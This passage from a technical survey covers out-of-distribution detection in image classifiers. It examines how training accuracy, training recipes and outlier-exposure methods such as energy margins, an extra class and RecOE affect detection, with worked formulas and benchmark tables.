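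The cow on the beach is a little different because its surroundings are new, so a detector might flag it. The user would then get a refusal instead of a wrong label, which may be safer. But the network still couldn't recognise the cow, and researchers who want detectors to flag only new classes would count this as a false alarm.

Accuracy also drops in this way in real use. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) describes a network that identifies animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Other researchers had trained it on more than three million images from 18 studies across the United States and published the results in 2020. Its accuracy was about 97% within its training domain and as low as about 36% on other datasets from the same region. These figures don't identify the cause of the drop. Differences in backgrounds, camera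 angles, distances and the mix of species could all have contributed.

Murray has also warned that a wildlife model can perform badly while appearing very confident in its conclusions, according to GeekWeek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, a Polish news report on the paper. The warning is general, and the paper gives no confidence scores for the camera network. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend testing a model on images from the place where it will be used, with labels checked by people. Such a test would reveal a shortcut that fails there, even if the model were confident in every prediction.

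## Whether more accurate classifiers detect unseen inputs better

More accurate classifiers might detect unseen classes better, even though the training objective does not require it. Several groups have tested this by measuring accuracy and detection on many trained networks. In the first comparisons, the two rose together. In a later comparison that varied only the training recipe, detection improved with accuracy only up to about the accuracy of a standard recipe.

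### Networks that improve on both measures

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on some classes of a dataset and tested whether the networks could recognise the remaining classes as unknown. With CIFAR-10, for example, they trained on six classes and held back four. They compared ordinary training, using the MSP as the score, with two versions of a more elaborate method. Across all datasets and methods, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

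That figure combines datasets of very different difficulty. Networks trained on handwritten digits are nearly always right and also detect unseen digits well, but both tasks are much harder on photographs of many kinds of object. Part of the correlation may therefore come from differences between the datasets rather than between the classifiers.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem by keeping the dataset and architecture fixed. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, a network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) reached 64.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 69.6%. Longer training, a better learning-rate schedule, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing raised these to 84.2% and 83.0%. Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of only 57.7% for the MSP on this test, from networks trained for 30 epochs. The improved baseline beat the best published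 results on four of six benchmarks, so some of the apparent advantage of more complex methods came from comparing them with undertrained networks.

To test networks trained on ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues chose 1,000 unseen classes far from the training classes in ImageNet's category tree and 1,000 close to them. Across different architectures, the correlation between accuracy on the training classes and AUROC for detecting unseen classes was 0.63 for the distant classes and 0.88 for the close ones. Within the ResNet family, the correlations were 1.00 and 0.99. Even so, a ResNet-50 with 78.8% accuracy had an AUROC of only 78.7% on the distant classes and 72.8% on the close ones.

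They offer two explanations for the relation. With unlimited data, the lowest possible cross-entropy gives probabilities that match how often the classifier is right. A classifier closer to that minimum should be less confident where it is likely to be wrong, and images of unseen classes may be such cases. But the guarantee covers only inputs from the training distribution, so extending it to unseen classes is an assumption. The other explanation comes from watching a network train. The features of known classes grew much longer than those of unknown classes, and longer features tend to produce larger logits. Vaze and colleagues therefore recommend the largest logit as the detection score:

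$$S_{\text{MLS}}(x) = \max_c f_c(x)$$

Like the energy score, it keeps the overall level of the logits. Most of the TinyImageNet figures above, including the 69.6% and the 83.0%, are based on this score.

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, mainly with the MSP. The unseen classes came from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each classifier, the paper sorted the unseen classes by the average confidence the classifier gave them and built eleven tests of increasing difficulty, each with 1,000 classes. Building separate tests for each classifier avoids using a test that is hard only for one particular network. At the hardest level, every classifier performed close to chance.

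The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the difficulty. Accuracy is therefore a weaker guide for choosing among good classifiers. The fall does not prove that extra accuracy stops helping, because a correlation usually shrinks when the sample covers a narrower range. Within that top fifth, Galil and colleagues found that a better guide was how well a classifier's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones on known classes, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77.

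Both ImageNet comparisons mix networks that differ in size, architecture and training, so they cannot show which of these improved detection. Some networks were also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so their training data already included many of the supposedly unseen classes. Vaze and colleagues acknowledge this overlap for their vision transformer, which has a different architecture from the ResNets. Galil and colleagues found that such pretraining improved detection, but prior exposure to the test classes could explain part of the gain.

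### One architecture and 56 training recipes

Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture the same by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on the same images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but with different training recipes. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using eight OOD datasets that ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

The original ResNet-50 recipe, their baseline, has an accuracy of 76.19%. Up to that level, detection improved with accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38. From there on the correlation was −0.082, and over all networks it was 0.04. The following selection comes from Krumpl and colleagues, who averaged the AUROC and FPR95 over all detectors and OOD datasets:

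| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| Original baseline | 76.2% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% | 52.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% | 58.9% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 86.7% | 55.1% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% | 62.9% |

A correlation of −0.082 is very weak. Its square is below 0.01, so accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. When two networks are both above the baseline, knowing which is more accurate barely helps predict how well a particular detector will do on a particular kind of OOD input.

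The published correlations treat each combination of network, detector and OOD dataset as a separate point, so differences between detectors and between OOD datasets hide much of the network's effect. Averaging each network's results from the supplement first gives correlations of about 0.76 up to the baseline and −0.58 from the baseline onwards. Of the 26 networks more accurate than the baseline, only two have a higher average AUROC, both by less than one percentage point. The averages therefore show the decline more clearly, but they combine 21 detectors and do not give the performance of any single detector that someone would use.

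Neither the rise nor the decline shows that accuracy itself affects detection. Of the 29 networks below the baseline, 15 were adversarially trained, meaning they were taught to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to fool them. These 15 include four of the five least accurate networks. Stronger adversarial training lowered both accuracy and AUROC, and much of the rise therefore reflects differences in the strength of this one unusual method.

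Within the adversarially trained group, the correlation was 0.38. Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation within the group with different augmentations, the group with self-supervised or contrastive pretraining, or the group with improved training schedules. The decline above the baseline thus seems to come mainly from differences between kinds of training recipe. MixUp and AugMix, for example, reach almost the same accuracy, but their average AUROCs differ by more than five points.

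### Misclassified inputs from known classes

Part of the benefit of accuracy comes from the way the AUROC counts ID inputs. If a classifier has accuracy $a$, a randomly chosen ID input is correctly classified with probability $a$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the AUROCs for separating OOD inputs from correctly classified and misclassified ID inputs. Krumpl and colleagues report these quantities for three detectors, averaged over networks and types of OOD input:

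| Detector | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The MSP is low for many misclassified ID inputs, so a detector that uses it often mistakes a difficult picture of a known class for a picture of an unknown one. GRAM uses statistics of the activations in several layers of the network, and its score is almost unrelated to whether the predicted label is correct. It is therefore useless for catching ordinary classification errors, but it distinguishes OOD inputs from misclassified ID inputs as well as it does from correctly classified ones.

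With the MSP figures in the table, raising accuracy from 55% to 76% would add about 4.8 points to the AUROC even if the scores within each group stayed the same. Going from 76% to 81% would add about 1.2 points. With GRAM, neither increase would affect the AUROC. Vaze and colleagues used the MSP for their first correlation and Galil and colleagues for most of their results, so some of the relation they found may come from more accurate classifiers misclassifying fewer ID inputs.

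Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) had suspected something similar in *A noisy elephant in the room*, which examines networks trained on incorrect labels. According to Krumpl and colleagues, that paper found that detection improved with accuracy almost entirely because of correctly classified ID inputs, while detectors often confused misclassified ID inputs with OOD inputs. Its experiments used small datasets and several architectures. In the ResNet-50 comparison, the AUROC rose and then fell for both correctly classified and misclassified ID inputs, so the changing proportions of the two cannot fully explain the pattern.

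### MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing

MixUp blends two training images and their labels, so an image made of 70% cat and 30% dog has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. Both discourage the network from fitting each training image with complete confidence. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines them with label smoothing and stronger augmentation, and averages the weights over training.

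Krumpl and colleagues compared these networks' features and logits with the baseline's. In the table, the spread and length of the features are relative to the baseline, and the error rates are for plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist.

| Recipe | Spread of features | Average length of features | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30.6% | 16.8% |
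| MixUp | 0.57 | 0.76 | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 0.32 | 0.48 | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

As the features became more compressed, the largest logits of different images moved closer together, and those of ID and OOD images overlapped more. This overlap harms detection, whereas shrinking every logit by the same factor would leave the FPR95 unchanged. ReAct has an additional problem because it clips large activations, and these training recipes alter the activation pattern it relies on.

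MixUp and CutMix reduced the effective number of dimensions that the features occupy, but TorchVision 2 roughly doubled it compared with the baseline, which does not fit a simple explanation based on compression. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of TorchVision 2's ingredients, because that network differs from the baseline in all of them at once.

The effect of label smoothing on confidence is easier to work out. With $K$ classes and a smoothing strength $s$, the target probability of class $c$ is

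$$t_c = \begin{cases} 1-s+s/K & \text{if } c \text{ is the correct class} \\ s/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_c} = p(c \mid x) - t_c$$

Gradient descent lowers a logit when this derivative is positive and raises it when the derivative is negative. The cat picture's logits of (6, 1, 1) give cat a probability of 0.987. Ordinary training has a target of 1, so it keeps raising the cat logit. With three classes and $s = 0.1$, the target is 0.933, which is below 0.987, so training lowers the logit instead. The loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the others by $\log 28$, or about 3.3, which is less than its current lead of 5.

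Suppose instead that the picture shows a dog. The model's confident prediction of "cat" is now wrong, and ordinary training pushes the cat logit down with a derivative of 0.987. Label smoothing reduces that derivative to 0.953, so it slightly weakens the correction of wrong answers, in addition to lowering confidence in correct ones. Both effects narrow the confidence gap between correct and incorrect predictions, and a user needs that gap to reject likely errors with a confidence threshold.

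This calculation covers training images of known classes, so it does not establish what happens with images of unseen classes. In the TinyImageNet experiment, adding label smoothing and gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training increased accuracy from 82.5% to 84.2% and AUROC from 78.2% to 83.0%, with the largest logit as the score. Vaze and colleagues chose the smoothing strength by accuracy, and on the other small benchmarks the best strength was zero. The evidence is mixed, and the harm to confidence-based rejection does not necessarily extend to every OOD test.

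### Changes within a single training run

A network can also get worse at detection during training while its accuracy improves. In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured the FPR95 of its energy score at successive stages. Detection was good at around epoch 60 and then worsened until training ended at epoch 100, although accuracy on ID test images was still improving. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because the loss on those test images was also still falling. They also found that detection was better at an earlier stage than at the end of training for other architectures, learning-rate schedules and training datasets.

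After epoch 60, the network became more confident on both ID and OOD images, and their energy scores overlapped more. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. The training images that the network still misclassified at epoch 60 lay near the boundaries between classes and often looked atypical for their class. To learn them, the network had to associate each label with more varied features, which may have made it more confident on unfamiliar images. Fine-tuning the network separately on typical and atypical images gave results that supported this account, but other changes late in training could contribute.

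Their remedy makes a finished network forget some of these images. It first switches off a random share of the weights and measures the average training loss $\hat{\ell}$ of the damaged network. Atypical images are the most sensitive to this damage, so $\hat{\ell}$ serves as an estimate of the loss before the network had memorised them. Fine-tuning then minimises, apart from a constant,

$$\left|\,\ell(f) - \hat{\ell}\,\right|$$

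where $\ell(f)$ is the current cross-entropy loss. If $\hat{\ell}$ is 0.2 and the finished network has a loss of 0.01, fine-tuning raises the loss until it is near 0.2. A second version leaves the original weights alone and learns which of them to switch off for detection, so that the classifier can keep its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report a marked fall in average FPR95. The method needs no OOD images for training, but someone still has to choose what share of the weights to switch off.

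These results are consistent with the benefit of longer training on TinyImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues compared finished networks from different runs. The longer runs also used better schedules and augmentation. A longer run can end with better detection than a shorter one even if its detection peaked before training ended.

### The network and the detector together

A network that works poorly with one detector may work well with another. Krumpl and colleagues divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The type of OOD input accounted for 34% and the pairing of network and detector for 21%, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. When they left out near-OOD inputs, on which most detectors do poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

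ReAct and SCALE, another method that reshapes activations, performed best or nearly best on the baseline network but lost much of their advantage on networks trained with other recipes. SCALE still had the best average rank of the 21 detectors. GRAM was more consistent, with an average AUROC only 1.7 points below its baseline result. Researchers usually develop new detectors on networks trained with the standard recipe, which may explain why some detectors work so well on those networks.

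All 56 networks share one architecture, so the study cannot show where the decline would begin for other architectures, or whether enlarging a network has the same effect as changing its training. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. These were more accurate than the baseline but no better at detecting OOD inputs, which agrees with the main result, though four networks are too few to establish a trend. Krumpl and colleagues also discuss work by Wang and colleagues, who found that more accurate networks tended to detect OOD inputs less well when trained with auxiliary outliers on large datasets.

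Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a property of a network that predicts which detectors suit it. They measured how tightly the features of each class cluster around their mean and how closely those means align with the weights of the classification head. They used networks trained in three ways on small image datasets, and fine-tuned vision transformers. Networks that were similar on these measures tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. The relation remained after they controlled for performance on ID data. They also compared OOD inputs only with correctly classified ID inputs, so the share of misclassified images could not explain the relation.

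Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used a model to predict good detectors from this geometry. When they moved from one small convolutional network to another, the model's shortlist contained a detector that performed much closer to the best available one than any single fixed choice did. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, so they do not offer a general rule for choosing a detector.

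Accuracy still helps rule out poorly trained networks, since basic improvements to training are likely to help detection too. Among networks at or above the standard recipe's accuracy, the more accurate one may be the worse choice, so an engineer should test each candidate with the detector it will run with. For networks trained with heavy regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours or GRAM, because these depend less on the size of particular activations.

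## Training with collected outliers

Ordinary training does not constrain how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs, because the loss is never computed on them. The most direct remedy is to collect auxiliary outliers, which are inputs from outside the training classes, and train the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. This works very well on standard tests with small images but less well on ImageNet. It can also make a classifier worse at labelling familiar objects that look different from the training images.

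### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the best-known version of the idea. It uses two streams of data. Each training step takes a batch of labelled ID images from one stream and a batch of outliers, which need no labels, from the other. When Li and colleagues later tested the method, they used 128 ID images and 256 outliers per step. Both batches pass through the same network, and the step changes the weights to lower a combined loss:

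$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p(c \mid x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the model's prediction for an outlier, and it is lowest when the model assigns each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$.

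Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses gives an outlier, a photograph of an airplane, the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The outlier term is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\,(\log 0.9 + 2\log 0.05) \approx 2.03$$

A uniform prediction would give the minimum loss, $\log 3$, or about 1.10. As with label smoothing, the derivative with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. Here it is 0.567 for cat and −0.283 for each of the other two classes, so training lowers the cat logit and raises the others.

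The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. At 0.5, the airplane's excess loss of 0.93 adds about 0.47 to the total loss, much more than the 0.013 from a cat picture that the classifier labels correctly with a probability of 0.987. They chose the weights using validation outliers that differed from the test outliers, and kept the weights low enough that accuracy hardly changed.

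After training, the detector uses the MSP as before, without the outliers. In most of the image experiments, ten more epochs with the combined loss were enough for a network that had already finished ordinary training. Training with outliers from the start could give even better results.

The original image results are averages over several OOD test sets that were separate from the auxiliary outliers:

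| Training data | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUPR before | AUPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 30.1% | 58.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 27.2% | 79.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 33.1% | 71.0% |

The test sets contained one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so a detector that guessed at random would have an AUPR of about 17%. When set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, the CIFAR-10 classifier also flagged 34.9% of ID inputs before outlier exposure and 9.5% afterwards. The method also worked on text. Using Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised the AUROC of a film-review classifier from 61.6% to 89.3%.

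Hendrycks and colleagues also applied the idea to a model that estimates how probable an image is instead of classifying it. Although they had trained it on CIFAR-10, it tended to assign higher probabilities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 15.8%. They added a loss that penalised the model unless it assigned ID images a higher probability than outliers by a set margin. This raised the AUROC on house numbers to 75.8%, although the outliers used in training were not house numbers.

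### Which outliers help

The outliers for the CIFAR and house-number classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, with images that also appear in CIFAR removed. The experiments often used only about 1% of it, and 50,000 images worked almost as well. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) notes that the collection's creators later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, so newer studies often use other outliers.

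The variety of the outliers mattered more than their quantity. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, its average AUPR was 78.5%. Thirty classes raised it to 85.1%, and fifty to only 85.3%. Using all of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. Copies of the training images with added noise did not help either, because the network learned to recognise the noise and remained confident about other unfamiliar images. More elaborate outliers can be generated, but real, varied images worked better in these experiments.

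The outliers need not resemble the OOD inputs that the detector will receive. Training with natural images as outliers made the house-number classifier better at flagging emojis and photographs of letters. But a trivial cue should not be enough to tell the outliers from the ID data. In the text experiments, processing the outliers to look more like the training text improved detection. Without this step, the network could satisfy the outlier term by learning to detect differences in formatting.

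Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest OOD inputs but made the detector slightly worse at flagging noise. A detector therefore can't learn everything it needs from the outliers closest to the training classes.

### Changes to the outlier term

Later methods keep the two streams but change what the network learns to do with an outlier. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score, also proposed a training loss for it. It sets two margins, $m_{\text{in}} < m_{\text{out}}$, and adds the penalties

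$$\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2$$

for an ID input $x$ and an outlier $x'$. Suppose the margins are −8 and −3. An ID picture with an energy of −6.01 costs 1.99², or about 4.0, so training lowers its energy. An outlier with the same energy costs 3.01², or about 9.1, so training raises it. An outlier with an energy of −2.01 costs nothing. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss controls the overall level of the logits, and it can do so without changing the class probabilities.

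Another option is to give the network an extra class for "none of these" and label every outlier with it. A classifier of cats, dogs and horses then has four outputs, and the correct label for an airplane is the fourth. The detection score can be either the probability of the extra class or the largest probability among the original classes, and the choice matters a good deal in practice.

*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) adds a second target, for ID inputs, by penalising the squared difference between the classifier's average top probability on ID images and its training accuracy. If the accuracy is 95% and the average top probability is 99%, the penalty pushes confidence down even when the predicted labels are right. For outliers, the paper replaces the cross-entropy with the sum of the absolute differences between each class probability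 and $1/K$. This sum is about 1.13 for the airplane's probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and zero for a uniform prediction.

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object to the uniform target itself. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it resembles a truck more than a cat, and a uniform target removes that information. They replace it with a softened copy of the network's own prediction, obtained by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

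$$q_T = \text{softmax}\big(f(x')/T\big)$$

If the network gives the bus a probability of 0.9 for truck and 0.05 for each of the other classes, a temperature of 4.5 produces a target of about 0.49 for truck and 0.26 for each of the others. The network learns the temperature $T$ during training, between 1 and 10. An extra loss term encourages a temperature that makes the targets nearly uniform.

Wan and colleagues prove that, in a single update, a suitable finite temperature narrows the gap between the two largest logits less than a uniform target would. The long-run effect is less clear because the target changes with the prediction. If $T$ stays above 1, softening changes every prediction except a uniform one, so without the classification loss, repeated updates would still lead towards uniform probabilities, only more slowly. Random soft labels also helped in one comparison, raising the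 AUROC on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100 from 81.4% to 84.1%, though results varied between runs by about two points. The learned temperature reached 86.0%, so keeping the resemblance to known classes probably explains only part of the gain.

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work with the features instead of the class probabilities. Their method, RecOE, learns one small set of directions that describes most of the variation in ID features and another that does the same for outliers. It scales each feature vector to length one, subtracts the mean of the relevant group, and measures the squared length of what remains after projection onto each set of directions. With these two reconstruction errors, the detection score is

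$$S(x) = E_{\text{outlier}}(x) - E_{\text{ID}}(x)$$

In an example with two features, both with a mean of zero, the ID direction is the first axis and the outlier direction is the second. An input at (0.8, 0.6) has an ID error of 0.6² = 0.36 and an outlier error of 0.8² = 0.64, so its score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. An input at (0.6, 0.8) has a score of −0.28.

Training lowers each group's error in its own subspace and penalises an error below a set margin in the other group's subspace. On CIFAR-10, this gave an average FPR95 of 4.4%, compared with 13.8% for ordinary outlier exposure. Both parts of the loss are necessary, since the average rose to 14.9% when Shen and colleagues removed the first and to 29.2% when they removed the second.

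### What the losses have in common

Bitterwolf and colleagues asked what several of these losses would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ came from the ID stream and not from the outlier stream:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{outlier}}(x)}$$

A network with a single output, trained only to tell the two streams apart, would learn this quantity. If the outliers have the same distribution as later OOD inputs, no score can rank inputs better than this one.

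With an extra class, the ideal probability of "none of these" is $1 - r(x)$. With energy margins, the ideal energy is

$$E(x) = r(x)\,m_{\text{in}} + \big(1-r(x)\big)\,m_{\text{out}}$$

which falls steadily as $r(x)$ rises. Both scores therefore put inputs in the same order as the simple discriminator does, and so have the same AUROC and FPR95. The methods look different, but ideally they estimate the same thing.

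Outlier exposure is an exception. For a given input, its expected loss is proportional to

$$-\sum_{c=1}^{K}\Big[r(x)\,p_{\text{ID}}(c \mid x) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}\Big]\log p(c \mid x)$$

where $p_{\text{ID}}(c \mid x)$ is the correct class probability for an ID input. A cross-entropy of this form is lowest when $p(c \mid x)$ equals the expression in brackets, so the ideal MSP is

$$\frac{1}{K} + r(x)\Big(\max_c p_{\text{ID}}(c \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

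The score combines the probability that the input is ID with the certainty of its label. With three classes, an ambiguous animal with an $r(x)$ of 0.8 and a top class probability of 0.5 has a score of about 0.47. An input with an $r(x)$ of 0.5 and a top class probability of 0.95 has a score of about 0.64, so it ranks as more familiar. This ranking is wrong if the training outliers represent future OOD inputs perfectly, but if they don't, the extra information from the classifier may help.

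The methods performed about equally well once Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them in the same way. An ordinary classifier had an FPR95 of 60.8%, averaged over five combinations of ID data and outliers. Outlier exposure had an average of 19.5%, the extra class had 19.3% to 19.6% depending on the score, and a discriminator sharing its features with a classifier had 18.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues had found an extra class less competitive, so some of the reported differences between methods may come from training details.

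With CIFAR-10, sharing features also lowered the average FPR95 of the classifier's own MSP from 53.0% to 29.3%, although no loss acted on its class probabilities for outliers. Learning to tell the streams apart had apparently made the network keep features it would otherwise have discarded. With CIFAR-100, however, the average FPR95 fell only from 67.6% to 67.2%.

### Inputs unlike the training outliers

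These averages hide large differences between kinds of OOD input. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the following CIFAR-10 networks with outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. The figures are FPR95 values:

| Method and score | New OpenImages photographs | House numbers | CIFAR-100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
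| Energy margins, energy | 1.4% | 10.4% | 65.6% |
| Extra class, its own probability | 0.1% | 2.4% | 72.0% |
| Extra class, largest original class | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% |
| Shared discriminator | 0.0% | 4.7% | 77.5% |

Every method detected new images from the outlier collection almost perfectly, and training with outliers also helped detect house numbers. On CIFAR-100 objects, outlier exposure did only slightly better than ordinary training, and the scores that depend most directly on the learned boundary between the two streams did worse. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the discriminator accepted 95.3% of the CIFAR-10 images, which is no better than chance.

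One likely reason is that the two CIFAR datasets come from the same source and have similar image quality. A discriminator can use these properties to separate CIFAR from OpenImages without learning which objects belong to the training classes. The largest probability among the original classes is less affected by this problem because the classifier also has to recognise the object. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend scores that combine both kinds of information when the OOD inputs are unknown.

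In a deliberately narrow test of the extra class, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They then showed it the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network had therefore not learned to assign all other inputs to the extra class.

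Two outlier classes are very few, and the earlier experiments with ten to fifty classes suggest that more variety would have helped, but variety does not remove the problem. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used images from 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six OOD test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. A detector trained with natural photographs can therefore fail on far-OOD inputs, which are usually easier to detect, even when a person would reject them at once.

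The difficulty grows with the number of training classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that outlier exposure was nearly perfect on the usual CIFAR-10 tests but did poorly on a larger benchmark based on ImageNet. Detection scores that depend on the length of the feature vector, especially the largest logit, did better there.

They measured distances between features and concluded that success on small benchmarks came largely from overlap between the auxiliary outliers and the OOD test images. Finding outliers that cover the possible shifts is hard for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes already include so many kinds of object. Their benchmark also separates new classes from changes in appearance. Earlier tests with ImageNet often mixed the two, so a method could do well on them by recognising a different style of photograph.

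More recent results agree with this. Wan and colleagues compared methods on three ID datasets, including 200 classes of ImageNet, for which they used the other 800 classes as outliers. The figures are average AUROCs:

| ID data and type of OOD input | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Extra class | Softened labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
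| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 88.2% | 89.8% | 89.2% |

On CIFAR, outlier training adds between about four and nine points of AUROC. On ImageNet-200, it adds one or two points for near-OOD inputs, but for far-OOD inputs ordinary training with the MSP has the highest AUROC of the four. The near-OOD gains on CIFAR may also be inflated, because one of the near-OOD test sets is Tiny ImageNet and the training outliers are other classes from the same collection.

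RecOE is the strongest response so far to the poor results of ordinary outlier exposure on ImageNet. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data and a larger ImageNet collection as outliers, Shen and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 36.3%, compared with 61.9% for ordinary exposure. The poor results may therefore come partly from ordinary exposure's use of class probabilities, not only from the outliers. A recent version of the Mahalanobis score, which needs no outliers, had an FPR95 of 49.5%, better than ordinary exposure but worse than RecOE. That comparison is not quite even, because the network used for the Mahalanobis score had an accuracy of 68.7%, while the network trained with RecOE had an accuracy of 75.7%.

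The advantage was much smaller when Shen and colleagues took the ID data from 100 ImageNet classes and the outliers from 800 others. RecOE lowered the FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, but its AUROC was 80.8%, five points below that of ordinary exposure. A user who wants to accept 95% of ID inputs would therefore prefer RecOE, but ordinary exposure must be better at many other thresholds.

### Unlabelled data from deployment

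If outliers help most when they resemble future OOD inputs, the natural place to collect them is the system's own stream of inputs. The stream is unlabelled, however, and most of it may be ID. If a share $\pi$ is OOD, its distribution is

$$P_{\text{stream}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{ID}} + \pi\,P_{\text{OOD}}$$

Treating the whole stream as outliers would train the network to give low confidence on ordinary cats and dogs. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, avoid this with constrained optimisation. They train the detector to accept as few stream inputs as possible while flagging no more than a fixed share of the labelled ID data as OOD, such as 5%, and keeping the classifier's error on that data below a set limit.

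Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 stream inputs are OOD. A detector that flags 5% of the 9,000 ID inputs accepts the other 8,550. If it also accepts 600 OOD inputs, it accepts 9,150 in total; if it accepts only 100, the total is 8,650. As long as the share of flagged ID inputs stays at 5%, the total falls only when the detector catches more OOD inputs, so training can reduce the total without labels for which stream inputs are OOD. Counts do not change smoothly with the network's weights, so the training replaces them with smooth losses and increases the penalty on a condition, such as the 5% rate, while the network violates it.

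The argument assumes that the ID part of the stream has the same distribution as the labelled data and that the stream contains enough OOD inputs. If only ten of 10,000 inputs were OOD, catching them all would lower the total by ten, but chance alone typically changes the number of flagged ID inputs by about 22.

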